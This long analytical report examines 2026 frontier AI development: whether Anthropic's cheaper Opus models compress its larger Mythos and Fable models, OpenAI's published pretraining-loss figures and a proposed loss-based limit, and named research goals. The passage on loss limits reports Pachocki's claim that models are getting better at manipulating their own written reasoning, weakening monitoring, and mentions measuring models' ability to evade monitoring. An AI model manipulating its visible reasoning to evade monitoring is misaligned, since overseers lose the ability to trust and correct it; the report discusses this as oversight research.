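In spring the larger tier cost five times as much as Opus, and since June it has cost two to two and a half times as much. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives the price of Mythos Preview, *Behold Mythos!* gives that of Fable 5, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives that of Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* gives the prices of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*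 (2026) gives the price of Opus 5.5, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives those of the November models.

### Where the security skills came from

Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview specifically for security work, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The company says the model's ability to attack software arose as it got better at programming, reasoning and working on its own. This is plausible, because a programmer who understands a fault well enough to fix it can often see how to exploit it.

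Opus 5 provides better evidence. Anthropic says it "intentionally avoided" training Opus 5 on security tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8, but that the model still improved substantially at them "as a result of becoming more generally capable". On OSS-Fuzz, a test Anthropic developed, Opus 5 found weaknesses about as successfully as Mythos 5 but was far worse at turning them into attacks.

The security skills were therefore not a capability target, but a developer can foresee an ability without training for it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked these skills since 2023. It called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was "already rapidly improving", where the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginners' tasks. Anyone following those results would have expected the next large model to be better at security work. Exploit development is the skill most likely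 to have been a surprise. Epoch AI collected about fifteen security benchmarks to check Anthropic's claims and concluded that Mythos Preview was "a major advance" in exploit development. Anthropic's public account of Mythos begins with the finished model, so outsiders can't tell how much of that advance the company had expected.

Anthropic may, however, have been aiming for better programming. 凤凰网's *Opus 5.5来了！性能赶超Fable，成本低至40%* (2026), a Chinese report on the Opus 5.5 launch, describes programming and long independent work as the abilities Anthropic cares about most. If that is right, the company scaled Mythos toward a broad goal it already had, and the ability that made the model famous was a by-product. That would be a more modest kind of exploration than training a model with no idea what it will be good for.

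### What the cheaper model matched

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the new model at the level of Fable 5.1 "on most work". In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the company is more specific about the abilities that could cause harm:

- Opus 5.5 met or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every security evaluation in the document.
- It was at or slightly above Mythos 5.1 in AI research and development, though still far from able to replace Anthropic's own researchers.
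- In biology and chemistry it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, and it shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below Anthropic's threshold for help with novel weapons.
- It was slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1 at planning and running a simulated covert influence campaign. Anthropic used a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training for this test.

The table shows some of the wider set of scores that Anthropic published in November, when it launched the next version of the larger model. In the security and protein-design rows, the 5.1 and 5.2 columns show Mythos, and the Opus 5.5 scores are without its safeguards. In the other rows, those two columns show Fable, and all three models had their safeguards on.

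| Evaluation | Fable or Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Fable or Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (security) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| CVE Rediscovery (security) | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Protein design | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 56.3% | 62.3% | 69.9% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research) | 52.6% | 58.7% | 74.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 65.6% | 67.7% | 74.2% |
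| AA-Briefcase (knowledge work, rubric score) | 61.5% | 61.2% | 66.1% |
| Remote Labor Index (knowledge work) | 17.9% | 21.3% | 41.3% |
| RoboDojo Sim (robotics) | 27.6% | 39.4% | 64.9% |

The full set has 15 scores for each model, and Opus 5.5 beats the 5.1 model on 14 of them. The exception is the rubric score on AA-Briefcase, where it trails by 0.3 points. Fable's safeguards may have lowered its scores where they refused part of a task, but probably not by much, since Mythos 5.2 scored only 0.7 points higher than Fable 5.2 on the science test. Anthropic chose which evaluations to publish, and a company launching a model has an incentive to choose flattering ones. But the November page advertised the larger model, so Anthropic had no obvious reason to make Opus 5.5 look good on it.

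### How long it took

Opus 5.5 came out 168 days, or about five and a half months, after the announcement of Mythos Preview. An unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview system card, *Claude Mythos Preview*, dates internal use of an early version to February 24. The interval from that date to the release of Opus 5.5 is almost seven months.

The cheaper tier gained these skills at different times. In May, Anthropic (2026) judged that Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Mythos Preview. By July 24, three and a half months after the announcement, Opus 5 was close to the larger tier at finding weaknesses. The cheaper tier took another two months to catch up in exploit development.

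Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, not with Mythos Preview, so the five-and-a-half-month figure depends on a chain of comparisons. The chain seems sound, because Anthropic reports gains in security from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 and found that Mythos 5.1 met or exceeded Mythos 5 on its security tests.

Opus 5.5 came three weeks after Mythos 5.1. On September 1, Mythos 5.1 was substantially ahead of Opus 5 on almost every security evaluation, but by September 22 Opus 5.5 had caught up with it or passed it. Anthropic almost certainly developed the two side by side, because three weeks is very little time to study a finished model, decide what to keep and train a cheaper one. Anthropic could still have learned from Mythos Preview, which it had been using since February.

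### Compression or a better recipe

This counts as compression only if Opus 5.5 is smaller than Mythos, and Anthropic has not published the size of either. *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed. A new tier at five times the price of Opus was very probably a larger model, but later prices don't reliably show how much larger. Fable 5 cost 60% less than Mythos Preview had two months earlier, but it was not necessarily smaller.

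The autumn price cuts are also suspiciously similar. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per token than Opus 5, and 凤凰网 reports that it writes over 30% faster. Fable 5.2 also costs 20% less than its predecessor, and its output is up to 30% faster, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A more natural explanation than matching cuts in model size is that Anthropic found a cheaper way to run all its models. In that case, part of the saving is unrelated to size, though Anthropic might instead have shrunk both models by about the same amount.

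Factual recall offers better evidence on size. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 is worse than Fable 5 at recalling facts, although it is better at many other tasks. Bojie Li found that such recall depends mainly on total parameters, which implies that Opus 5 has fewer than Fable 5. This evidence is only suggestive, because a developer can also lower a model's score on recall tests by training it to admit when it is unsure. Opus 5.5 is in the same tier as Opus 5 and is cheaper still, so it is probably also smaller than Fable 5.1.

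Even if Opus 5.5 is smaller than Mythos, Anthropic may not have used Mythos to make it. Newer training text could account for some of the improvement. Opus 5's knowledge runs to May 2026 and Opus 5.5's to June, so Anthropic has evidently been updating the training data between versions, and better text was the largest source of savings in Patel and Han's experiments. Better reinforcement learning could account for more, since it can teach a model of any size to reach an answer in fewer steps. Anthropic says that typical work costs 40% less on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, although the price per token fell by only 20%. If nothing else had changed, Opus 5.5 would be using a quarter fewer tokens for the same work, since $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$. The real reduction is probably smaller, because Anthropic also cut the price of rereading stored text by 60%, according to Franzen.

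The Opus tier had already been improving quickly. Opus 5 came out eight weeks after Opus 4.8 at the same price per token, yet it more than doubled its predecessor's score on Frontier-Bench, a set of software engineering tasks. Either a better training method or training on a stronger model's outputs could produce a jump like that.

Anthropic has not said whether it trained Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 on anything that a Mythos model wrote. The training summary in the Mythos Preview card lists only broad categories (public web text, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data) and doesn't name the model that produced the synthetic data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between the training summary for the November models and those in earlier cards.

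Anthropic has been more open about distillation by outsiders. The *System Card* for Fable 5 mentions safeguards against users who try to distil the model, so Anthropic evidently thinks the model's outputs would be valuable to a rival training its own. They would be at least as valuable to Anthropic, which can also see the probabilities behind them and needs nobody's permission to use them. Anthropic probably does use them, but the public record supports this only as a guess based on the company's incentives.

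Even if Mythos did teach Opus, the second half of the exploration-and-compression account fits security skill poorly. Anthropic didn't want more of that skill in Opus 5 and avoided training for it, but got much of it as a side effect of making the model better at ordinary work, as it had with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's statement about avoiding such training covers Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. It may have changed course for Opus 5.5, which would help explain why the gap in exploit development closed so fast. The account fits programming and office work better, but Anthropic didn't need Mythos to learn that its customers wanted those skills.

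### Why the larger tier continued

Anthropic continued with the larger tier after September, which suggests that the larger model had a purpose beyond showing what a cheaper one should do. The larger tier was back in the lead within about seven weeks. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 beat Opus 5.5 on 14 of the 15 scores that Anthropic published, and Fable 5.2 scored almost twice as high on the Remote Labor Index.

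Mowshowitz found Fable 5.2 not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommended it for tasks that are difficult, complex or long. One of Anthropic's biology exercises is consistent with this. Graders estimated that the participating teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. The cheaper model had thus caught up with one version of the larger model, but the next version moved ahead, mostly on harder work.

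This pattern is compatible with exploration if it continues indefinitely, with the large model always one step ahead of the small one. It is equally compatible with an ordinary product range. Anthropic charges twice as much for Fable 5.2 as for Opus 5.5, sells a faster version at double that price, and runs programmes to vet the organisations that want Mythos. A company doesn't need these measures to find out what a model can do, although the income helps pay for the research.

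The November gains also don't obviously come from making the model bigger. Fable 5.2 is cheaper and faster than Fable 5.1, whereas a simple increase in size would have made it more expensive and slower. Whatever Anthropic did to improve the larger tier between September and November, similar improvements could have produced Opus 5.5 without any help from Mythos.

Rivalry explains at least some of the timing. Three days before Opus 5.5 came out, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering bringing forward the release of a new model because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was winning back business customers, according to 凤凰网. Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same as Fable 5.1, and Opus 5.5 cost 60% less than either. Franzen saw the launch as part of a wider contest over how much useful work a model does per dollar. A company in that contest would want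 a cheaper model as soon as it could make one, whether or not it had finished exploring the expensive one.

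## OpenAI's pretraining record from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI is as secretive as Anthropic about the size of its recent models, but in November 2026 it published the pretraining loss of its base models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, released that month. This loss depends only on pretraining, so the figures help to show how much OpenAI gained from better base models and how much from the reinforcement learning that followed. They also include GPT-4.5, OpenAI's clearest attempt to improve a model by making it much bigger.

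### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model so far, in February 2025 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. The output price was fifteen times GPT-4o's. In OpenAI's launch tests, GPT-4.5 correctly answered 62.5% of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. On AIME 2024, the school mathematics competition, it scored 36.7%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. But OpenAI's o3-mini, a far cheaper reasoning model released four weeks earlier, scored 87.3%. Bojie Li's work on stored facts gives reason to expect the jump in factual recall from a bigger model. In mathematics, training a model to reason at length evidently worked much better than making it bigger.

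OpenAI called GPT-4.5 a research preview. At launch, the company said it was still exploring what the model could do and hoped people would use it in ways OpenAI had not expected. Few developers' public statements come closer to describing open exploration, although OpenAI made this one after training the model.

The team's measure of success is also consistent with exploration. According to Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, the GPT-4.5 team relied on loss more than on benchmarks because it saw pretraining as compression. Compression here means storing text in fewer bits, which a program can do if it predicts the text well. The team believed that a model can do this only by discovering structure in the text. The idea comes from Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction that favours the shortest program able to reproduce the data. A team with this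 view can aim for a lower loss and expect a more intelligent model without specifying any particular capability.

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which cost $8 per million output tokens, and said that it matched or beat GPT-4.5 on many important abilities. In July OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API and promised to carry over the writing quality and humour that developers had liked to later models. This sequence fits the exploration-and-compression account almost exactly, including the company learning from the large model what to keep. But GPT-4.1 appeared less than seven weeks after GPT-4.5, so OpenAI must have been developing it before users had given much feedback.

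Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5. It thought OpenAI could get more improvement for its money by doing more reinforcement learning on a smaller model, and it expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6. Part of this account can be checked against OpenAI's loss figures.

### What the loss figures mean

OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures from Pachocki's accompanying essay. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

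These numbers are easier to grasp as probabilities. Because the loss $L$ is an average of negative natural logarithms, the typical probability that the model gave to the true next token is

$$p = e^{-L}.$$

This comes to about 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model at 0.76. These are geometric means, so one badly predicted token lowers them more than it would lower an ordinary average. If a model gives one token 90% and the next 16%, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is only 38%. These losses are all far below the 3.11 in the chocolate example because code is much more repetitive than the opening of an invented sentence.

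The increase from 40% to 47% over more than three years is small for a single token, but it compounds over a longer text. For a typical 20-token line of code, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the true line about 20 times the probability that GPT-4 gives it, since $e^{20 \times 0.15} \approx 20$. Over 100 tokens, the factor is more than three million. Weights & Biases similarly argues that small improvements in loss can bring disproportionately large changes in what a model does. The arithmetic supports this only for reproducing a particular text, though, and a program can work without matching the one that OpenAI's engineers wrote.

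Anthropic replied to OpenAI twelve days later with its own loss curve, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists the losses of four more OpenAI models and their scores on AECI, a capability index on which higher is better.

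| Model | Pretraining loss (approx.) | Typical probability of the true token | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37.2% | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40.3% | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |
| Model that began producing major mathematics | 0.76 | 46.8% | – |

### Rising ability with a flat loss

Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely moved from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. This is consistent with Bojie Li's rough estimate that GPT-5 has 2 trillion parameters, close to the usual figure for GPT-4.

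The clearest example is GPT-4o and o3, whose base models predict OpenAI's code almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o's loss by many times as much as o3 did, but gained only 10 points. The larger base model therefore helped, but reinforcement learning helped more than twice as much. Anthropic's results were similar on a smaller scale, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 despite having nearly the same loss.

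The pretraining loss could hardly have reflected o3's improvement, because it measures the base model before reinforcement learning begins. Reasoning at length doesn't lower the loss either, according to overfeed.news' summary of Pachocki's essay. A reasoning model gets much of its advantage from writing thousands of tokens before it answers, but in a loss test it has to give a probability for each token of a fixed text and can't write out its working first.

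Epoch AI also found that, on three of the four measures it studied, abilities began to improve faster around the time reasoning models arrived. Developers made several changes within the same few months, including heavier reinforcement learning and more compute at inference, so Epoch AI could not isolate the cause. The fourth measure, built from the programming test WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The test allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress may not have sped up there because recent reinforcement learning has concentrated on other kinds of task. If so, reinforcement learning mostly improves the abilities developers choose to train.

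OpenAI had made such a choice by mid-2023. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki recalls that the first results from the RLSlow research project convinced him that OpenAI could scale up the training of models that form their own chains of thought. More than a year before it released o1, OpenAI knew what kind of ability it wanted and had early evidence that it could get it. OpenAI seems to have been most target-directed in the years that followed, which were also the years when its base models improved least.

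### The break in early 2026

Pretraining then began to improve quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

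The ratio depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times. Few models came out after February, so each one strongly affects the second line. Cotra and Denain's fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2.

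Under scaling laws, steady growth in compute would not be expected to produce a break like this. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times the training compute, since $(0.91/0.76)^{20} \approx 37$. This is only a rough estimate because their exponent came from a different kind of text. A company could also reach the same loss with less compute by training more efficiently, and the explanations for the break differ mainly in where the extra compute or efficiency came from.

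One possibility is that AI had begun to speed up AI research. 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), a Chinese report on Pachocki's essay, gives OpenAI's evidence for this. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and Codex, its coding agent, contributed to insights about pretraining. But agents that could complete fewer than a quarter of these tasks in March probably did not cause a break in February, especially since the research behind a model comes before its training run. AI may have helped with the later models, up to GPT-6.2. Pachocki seems to expect the main effect later, since he writes that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

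In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, offers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and applied all the improvements its researchers had accumulated. It also had far more computing power by then than its earlier base models had used, so it could make each new run bigger than the last. gw estimates that about five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and notes that outsiders usually estimate three or four months for a very large run. That would leave time for a few overlapping runs.

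gw does not claim that this is definitely true, only that it is the hypothesis other explanations have to beat, and considers it a mistake that METR left it out. It does fit the flat years better than a sudden contribution from AI. It also gets some support from Anthropic's loss curve. In an update that Techkoll describes, METR says that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 too, but less clearly than OpenAI's, and that part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A company that had not fallen behind would have less catching up to do. But catching up at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic accelerated at all, so AI-assisted research or faster growth in compute across the industry may account for some of the change.

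Delayed research and a catch-up in compute would have similar effects on a graph of loss against release date. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which could distinguish the two explanations. The new models would lie further along the old curve if OpenAI had only used more compute, and below it if OpenAI had found better methods. This graph would still not show whether people or AI agents had found the methods. The next few models might, because a backlog of human research would eventually run out, unlike a research process that AI keeps accelerating.

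The break could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI and existential risk, raised this concern. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of text for the test. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models split text into tokens. Suppose the total loss over a file is 910 and the old method splits it into 1,000 tokens, for an average loss of 0.91 per token. If the new method splits the same file into 950 tokens, an equally good model will average about 0.96. An uncorrected change like this could have hidden some progress before 2024 and made the earlier line too flat, but it could not have produced the steep fall two years later.

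Raschka expects some gains in pretraining to come from dull work such as deciding how much code to train on. If OpenAI trained its recent models on more code, the drop in their loss on OpenAI's codebase would overstate their improvement at predicting other text.

### A number without a list of abilities

According to 虎嗅网, Pachocki associates losses below 0.8 with transformative abilities in mathematics and computer security in his essay. He expects "further transformative capabilities" as losses fall to between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability of the true token reaches about 50%. At the rate METR measured for 2026, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to this range in five or six months.

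OpenAI stated this numerical goal before it announced any model in the range, which is more than it published before GPT-3. But the goal is not a capability target, because Pachocki doesn't list the abilities he expects, and a loss of 0.69 could come with better drug design, better persuasion or neither. Safety staff could use the number to decide when to test a model, but not what to test it for. The forecast would also be hard to disprove, since almost any large improvement might count as transformative.

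The earlier thresholds don't make the next one much more precise. OpenAI connected losses of 0.8 and 0.76 with particular abilities after training the models and seeing what they could do. Yudkowsky was responding to these figures when he said that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. The best counterexample is probably OpenAI's quite accurate forecast of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, but that forecast covered programming problems that smaller models could already sometimes solve. Nobody has produced an equally specific forecast of the abilities that came with losses below 0.8.

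*An Alien Mind*, which Pachocki published eleven weeks before the loss figures, explains why he might expect powerful abilities without being able to name them. He says OpenAI works hard to develop principled algorithms and make testable predictions, but he still regards its large training runs as experiments. He also writes that there is no satisfactory theory of how a model will generalize, or apply its training to new situations, and that people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. OpenAI can therefore forecast a run's loss, but it treats much of the rest of the result as something to find out.

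In September, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was not prioritising mathematical research. By November, he was citing mathematical results as his evidence that a loss of 0.76 mattered. This suggests that much of the mathematical ability came from general improvement. But OpenAI may still have included mathematics in training at a lower priority, since developers often use problems with checkable answers for reinforcement learning.

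Pachocki distinguishes between creating general ability in pretraining and later harnessing it for particular skills. The exploration account could therefore be right about pretraining, and the target account about the later work. *An Alien Mind* supports this division, since Pachocki says OpenAI spends a lot of time deciding which skills to prioritise, based on which will matter most in the next few years.

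GPT-4.5 had a better base model than o3 but was not more capable, which is a problem for the strongest version of the view that intelligence comes mainly from pretraining. Pachocki could answer that reinforcement learning drew out abilities that o3's base model already had, and that GPT-4.5 would have done better with the same training. Qwen's experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model gives this some support, since reinforcement learning did not widen the range of AIME problems that the model could solve at all, but the model was small and the test was short. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether o3's base model could already have solved the hardest problems that o3 solves.

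### What loss leaves out

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool that developers can use to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He shared Anthropic's curve partly because companies rarely publish such data. According to oaoage, the two companies' figures come from different sets of code, so it makes sense to compare how fast they fall but not how low they are. Kaplan's main objection is that large-scale reinforcement learning made models much more capable but left the loss almost unchanged.

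Abilities improved faster around 2024, while OpenAI's loss was flat. In 2026 OpenAI's loss fell much faster, but Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index shows a matching acceleration. This is surprising if a better base model makes everything built on it more capable.

METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested an explanation in a December 5, 2026 note described by Techkoll. They think models differ both in how good their base models are and in how effectively they turn additional output tokens into better results. Both capability indexes let a model write as much as is useful, so a better base model or more effective use of tokens can raise its score. OpenAI's models have relied on these two factors to different degrees over time.

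Suppose, using invented numbers, that in one year better use of output tokens adds 12 points to a company's index score and better pretraining adds 3. The next year, better use of tokens adds 5 points and better pretraining adds 10. The score rises by 15 points each year, in a straight line, even though the gain from pretraining has more than tripled.

This would explain the figures, but it requires progress in using tokens to slow down at about the time pretraining speeds up. That could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and computing power from token use to pretraining. Alternatively, the fall in loss may partly reflect a gain specific to code, or the indexes may lag behind what the new base models can do. METR presents the note as unfinished research that has had less review than its reports. 虎嗅网 cites a METR estimate that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times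 the historical rate, which suggests that progress has accelerated for some models, though the cause is still uncertain.

### Limits set by loss

Pachocki published the figures partly to support a proposal that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes it, each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone, and could then continue to the next limit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports the idea. So does Cotra, who called loss a natural measure for this purpose in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes.

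A limit on loss has some practical advantages. Developers can forecast loss before paying for a training run, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and Lorica notes that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, argued that a loss limit is also much better than a compute limit. A company under a compute limit could keep producing stronger models by using each operation more efficiently, but that improvement would count toward a loss limit.

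A limit on loss also suits a developer that doesn't know what its next model will be able to do. If OpenAI could predict that a particular dangerous ability would appear at a loss of 0.70, it could write the limit in terms of that ability. A limit on loss lets it agree to stop without knowing what the model will be able to do at that point. This is some evidence that OpenAI is uncertain, although it may also have chosen loss because a company can easily dispute the results of a capability test.

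Kaplan objects that companies could change the number by altering how they organise training or format the test, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Lorica reports that Anthropic also warns that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Anthropic would prefer to combine several measures, including a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

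Much of the disagreement depends on whether gains from pretraining or from reinforcement learning are harder to control. *An Alien Mind* gives a reason to worry about pretraining. OpenAI monitors its models largely by reading their written reasoning, and Pachocki says that better pretraining makes them much smarter even when they write no reasoning. A company that improved its models only by having them reason longer could, in principle, still inspect that reasoning. But Pachocki also says that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and that this kind of monitoring is becoming less reliable overall. Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning is therefore reasonable even on Pachocki's account.

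The effect of a limit on loss also depends on how much models can improve without a better base model. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated this from reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equally good base models, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other pretraining data. If it applied to the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would apply, particularly once the limit meant companies could improve their models only through more reinforcement learning and inference compute.

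## Goals named in advance: automated AI research and famous mathematics problems

In an October 2025 livestream, Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. These goals were much more specific than the forecast OpenAI made about a year later, when it said lower losses would bring powerful abilities but didn't name them. The goals are probably the best evidence that developers pursue known targets, because OpenAI named both the ability and the date and later reported publicly on whether it had succeeded.

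### The research intern

The two goals differ mainly in how much the system does alone. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, the intern would significantly speed up human researchers, and the later system would run research projects by itself. Pachocki gave more detail in a March 2026 interview with Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review. A summary of the interview, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, describes the intern as a system that can independently handle tasks that would take a person a few days.

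On September 6, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Working under human direction is easier than working independently, but the earlier wording comes from an interview summary and may not be OpenAI's own.

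By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at public prices. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power than before.

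The evidence that agents can do the tasks in the definition is weaker. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but OpenAI says agents still needed a lot of human steering, especially on complex tasks. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Human interns need help too, so this doesn't refute OpenAI's claim. But the definition has no pass mark, and OpenAI wrote it and measured the results, which left the company a lot of room to declare success.

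It is also unclear how much the goal shaped the result. The Information called Pachocki's statement a "very specific prediction", and a prediction can come true without anyone working towards it. If agents were going to become good at multi-day tasks anyway, OpenAI could have chosen the date by extending a trend.

Pachocki, who heads OpenAI's research, writes in his essay *An Alien Mind* that the company focuses its research towards recursive self-improvement and, as a result, puts less effort into mathematics than it could. He is directly stating that OpenAI chooses which abilities to improve. Mowshowitz summarises the essay as making a broader claim, that companies can steer progress in AI and have so far steered it largely towards recursive self-improvement.

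OpenAI's control is limited, however. Pachocki also says that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones, and deciding which research is worth doing is surely hard to measure. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote, and people set the priorities and decided whether to scale a system up.

Pachocki doesn't seem to want the goal reached as fast as possible. He writes in an essay that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, noted that OpenAI published the essay on the same day as its research figures.

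### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

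In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The apparent contradiction between the two statements may come from different meanings of "recursive self-improvement". The News International uses the term for AI that helps scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, had applied a much stricter standard in August. In *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*, a Chinese report on a conference talk, 鲍 explains the term as a model redesigning its whole architecture and developing new models independently. Sekhon said that the technology was far from this stage and that models helping to design parts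 of other models were only a precursor. By that standard, Kavukcuoglu was probably describing the precursor.

AI can also help a lot with one part of research without speeding up the whole very much. Suppose, for illustration, that writing code takes 10% of the time on a project and AI makes it three times faster. The project then takes $0.9 + 0.1/3 \approx 0.93$ of the original time, a saving of about 7%. Even if coding took 30% of the time, the saving would be only 20%. OpenAI warns that research has many bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with the company's own measures of agent use.

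Things may have changed at Google in the six weeks between the statements, but that is a short time for research to speed up noticeably. The October finding comes from a formal risk assessment, so it is better evidence than the November remark, which was made in an interview. The finding suggests that Google was still getting its unusual gains from more compute, even though it was hoping for AI that improves itself.

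### How OpenAI came to solve Navier–Stokes

A mathematics problem is a much clearer target than a research intern, because everyone can agree on whether a proof is correct. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, chosen by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000, asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth under these equations must stay smooth. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that it does not have to. In the solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. The fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its total energy stays finite.

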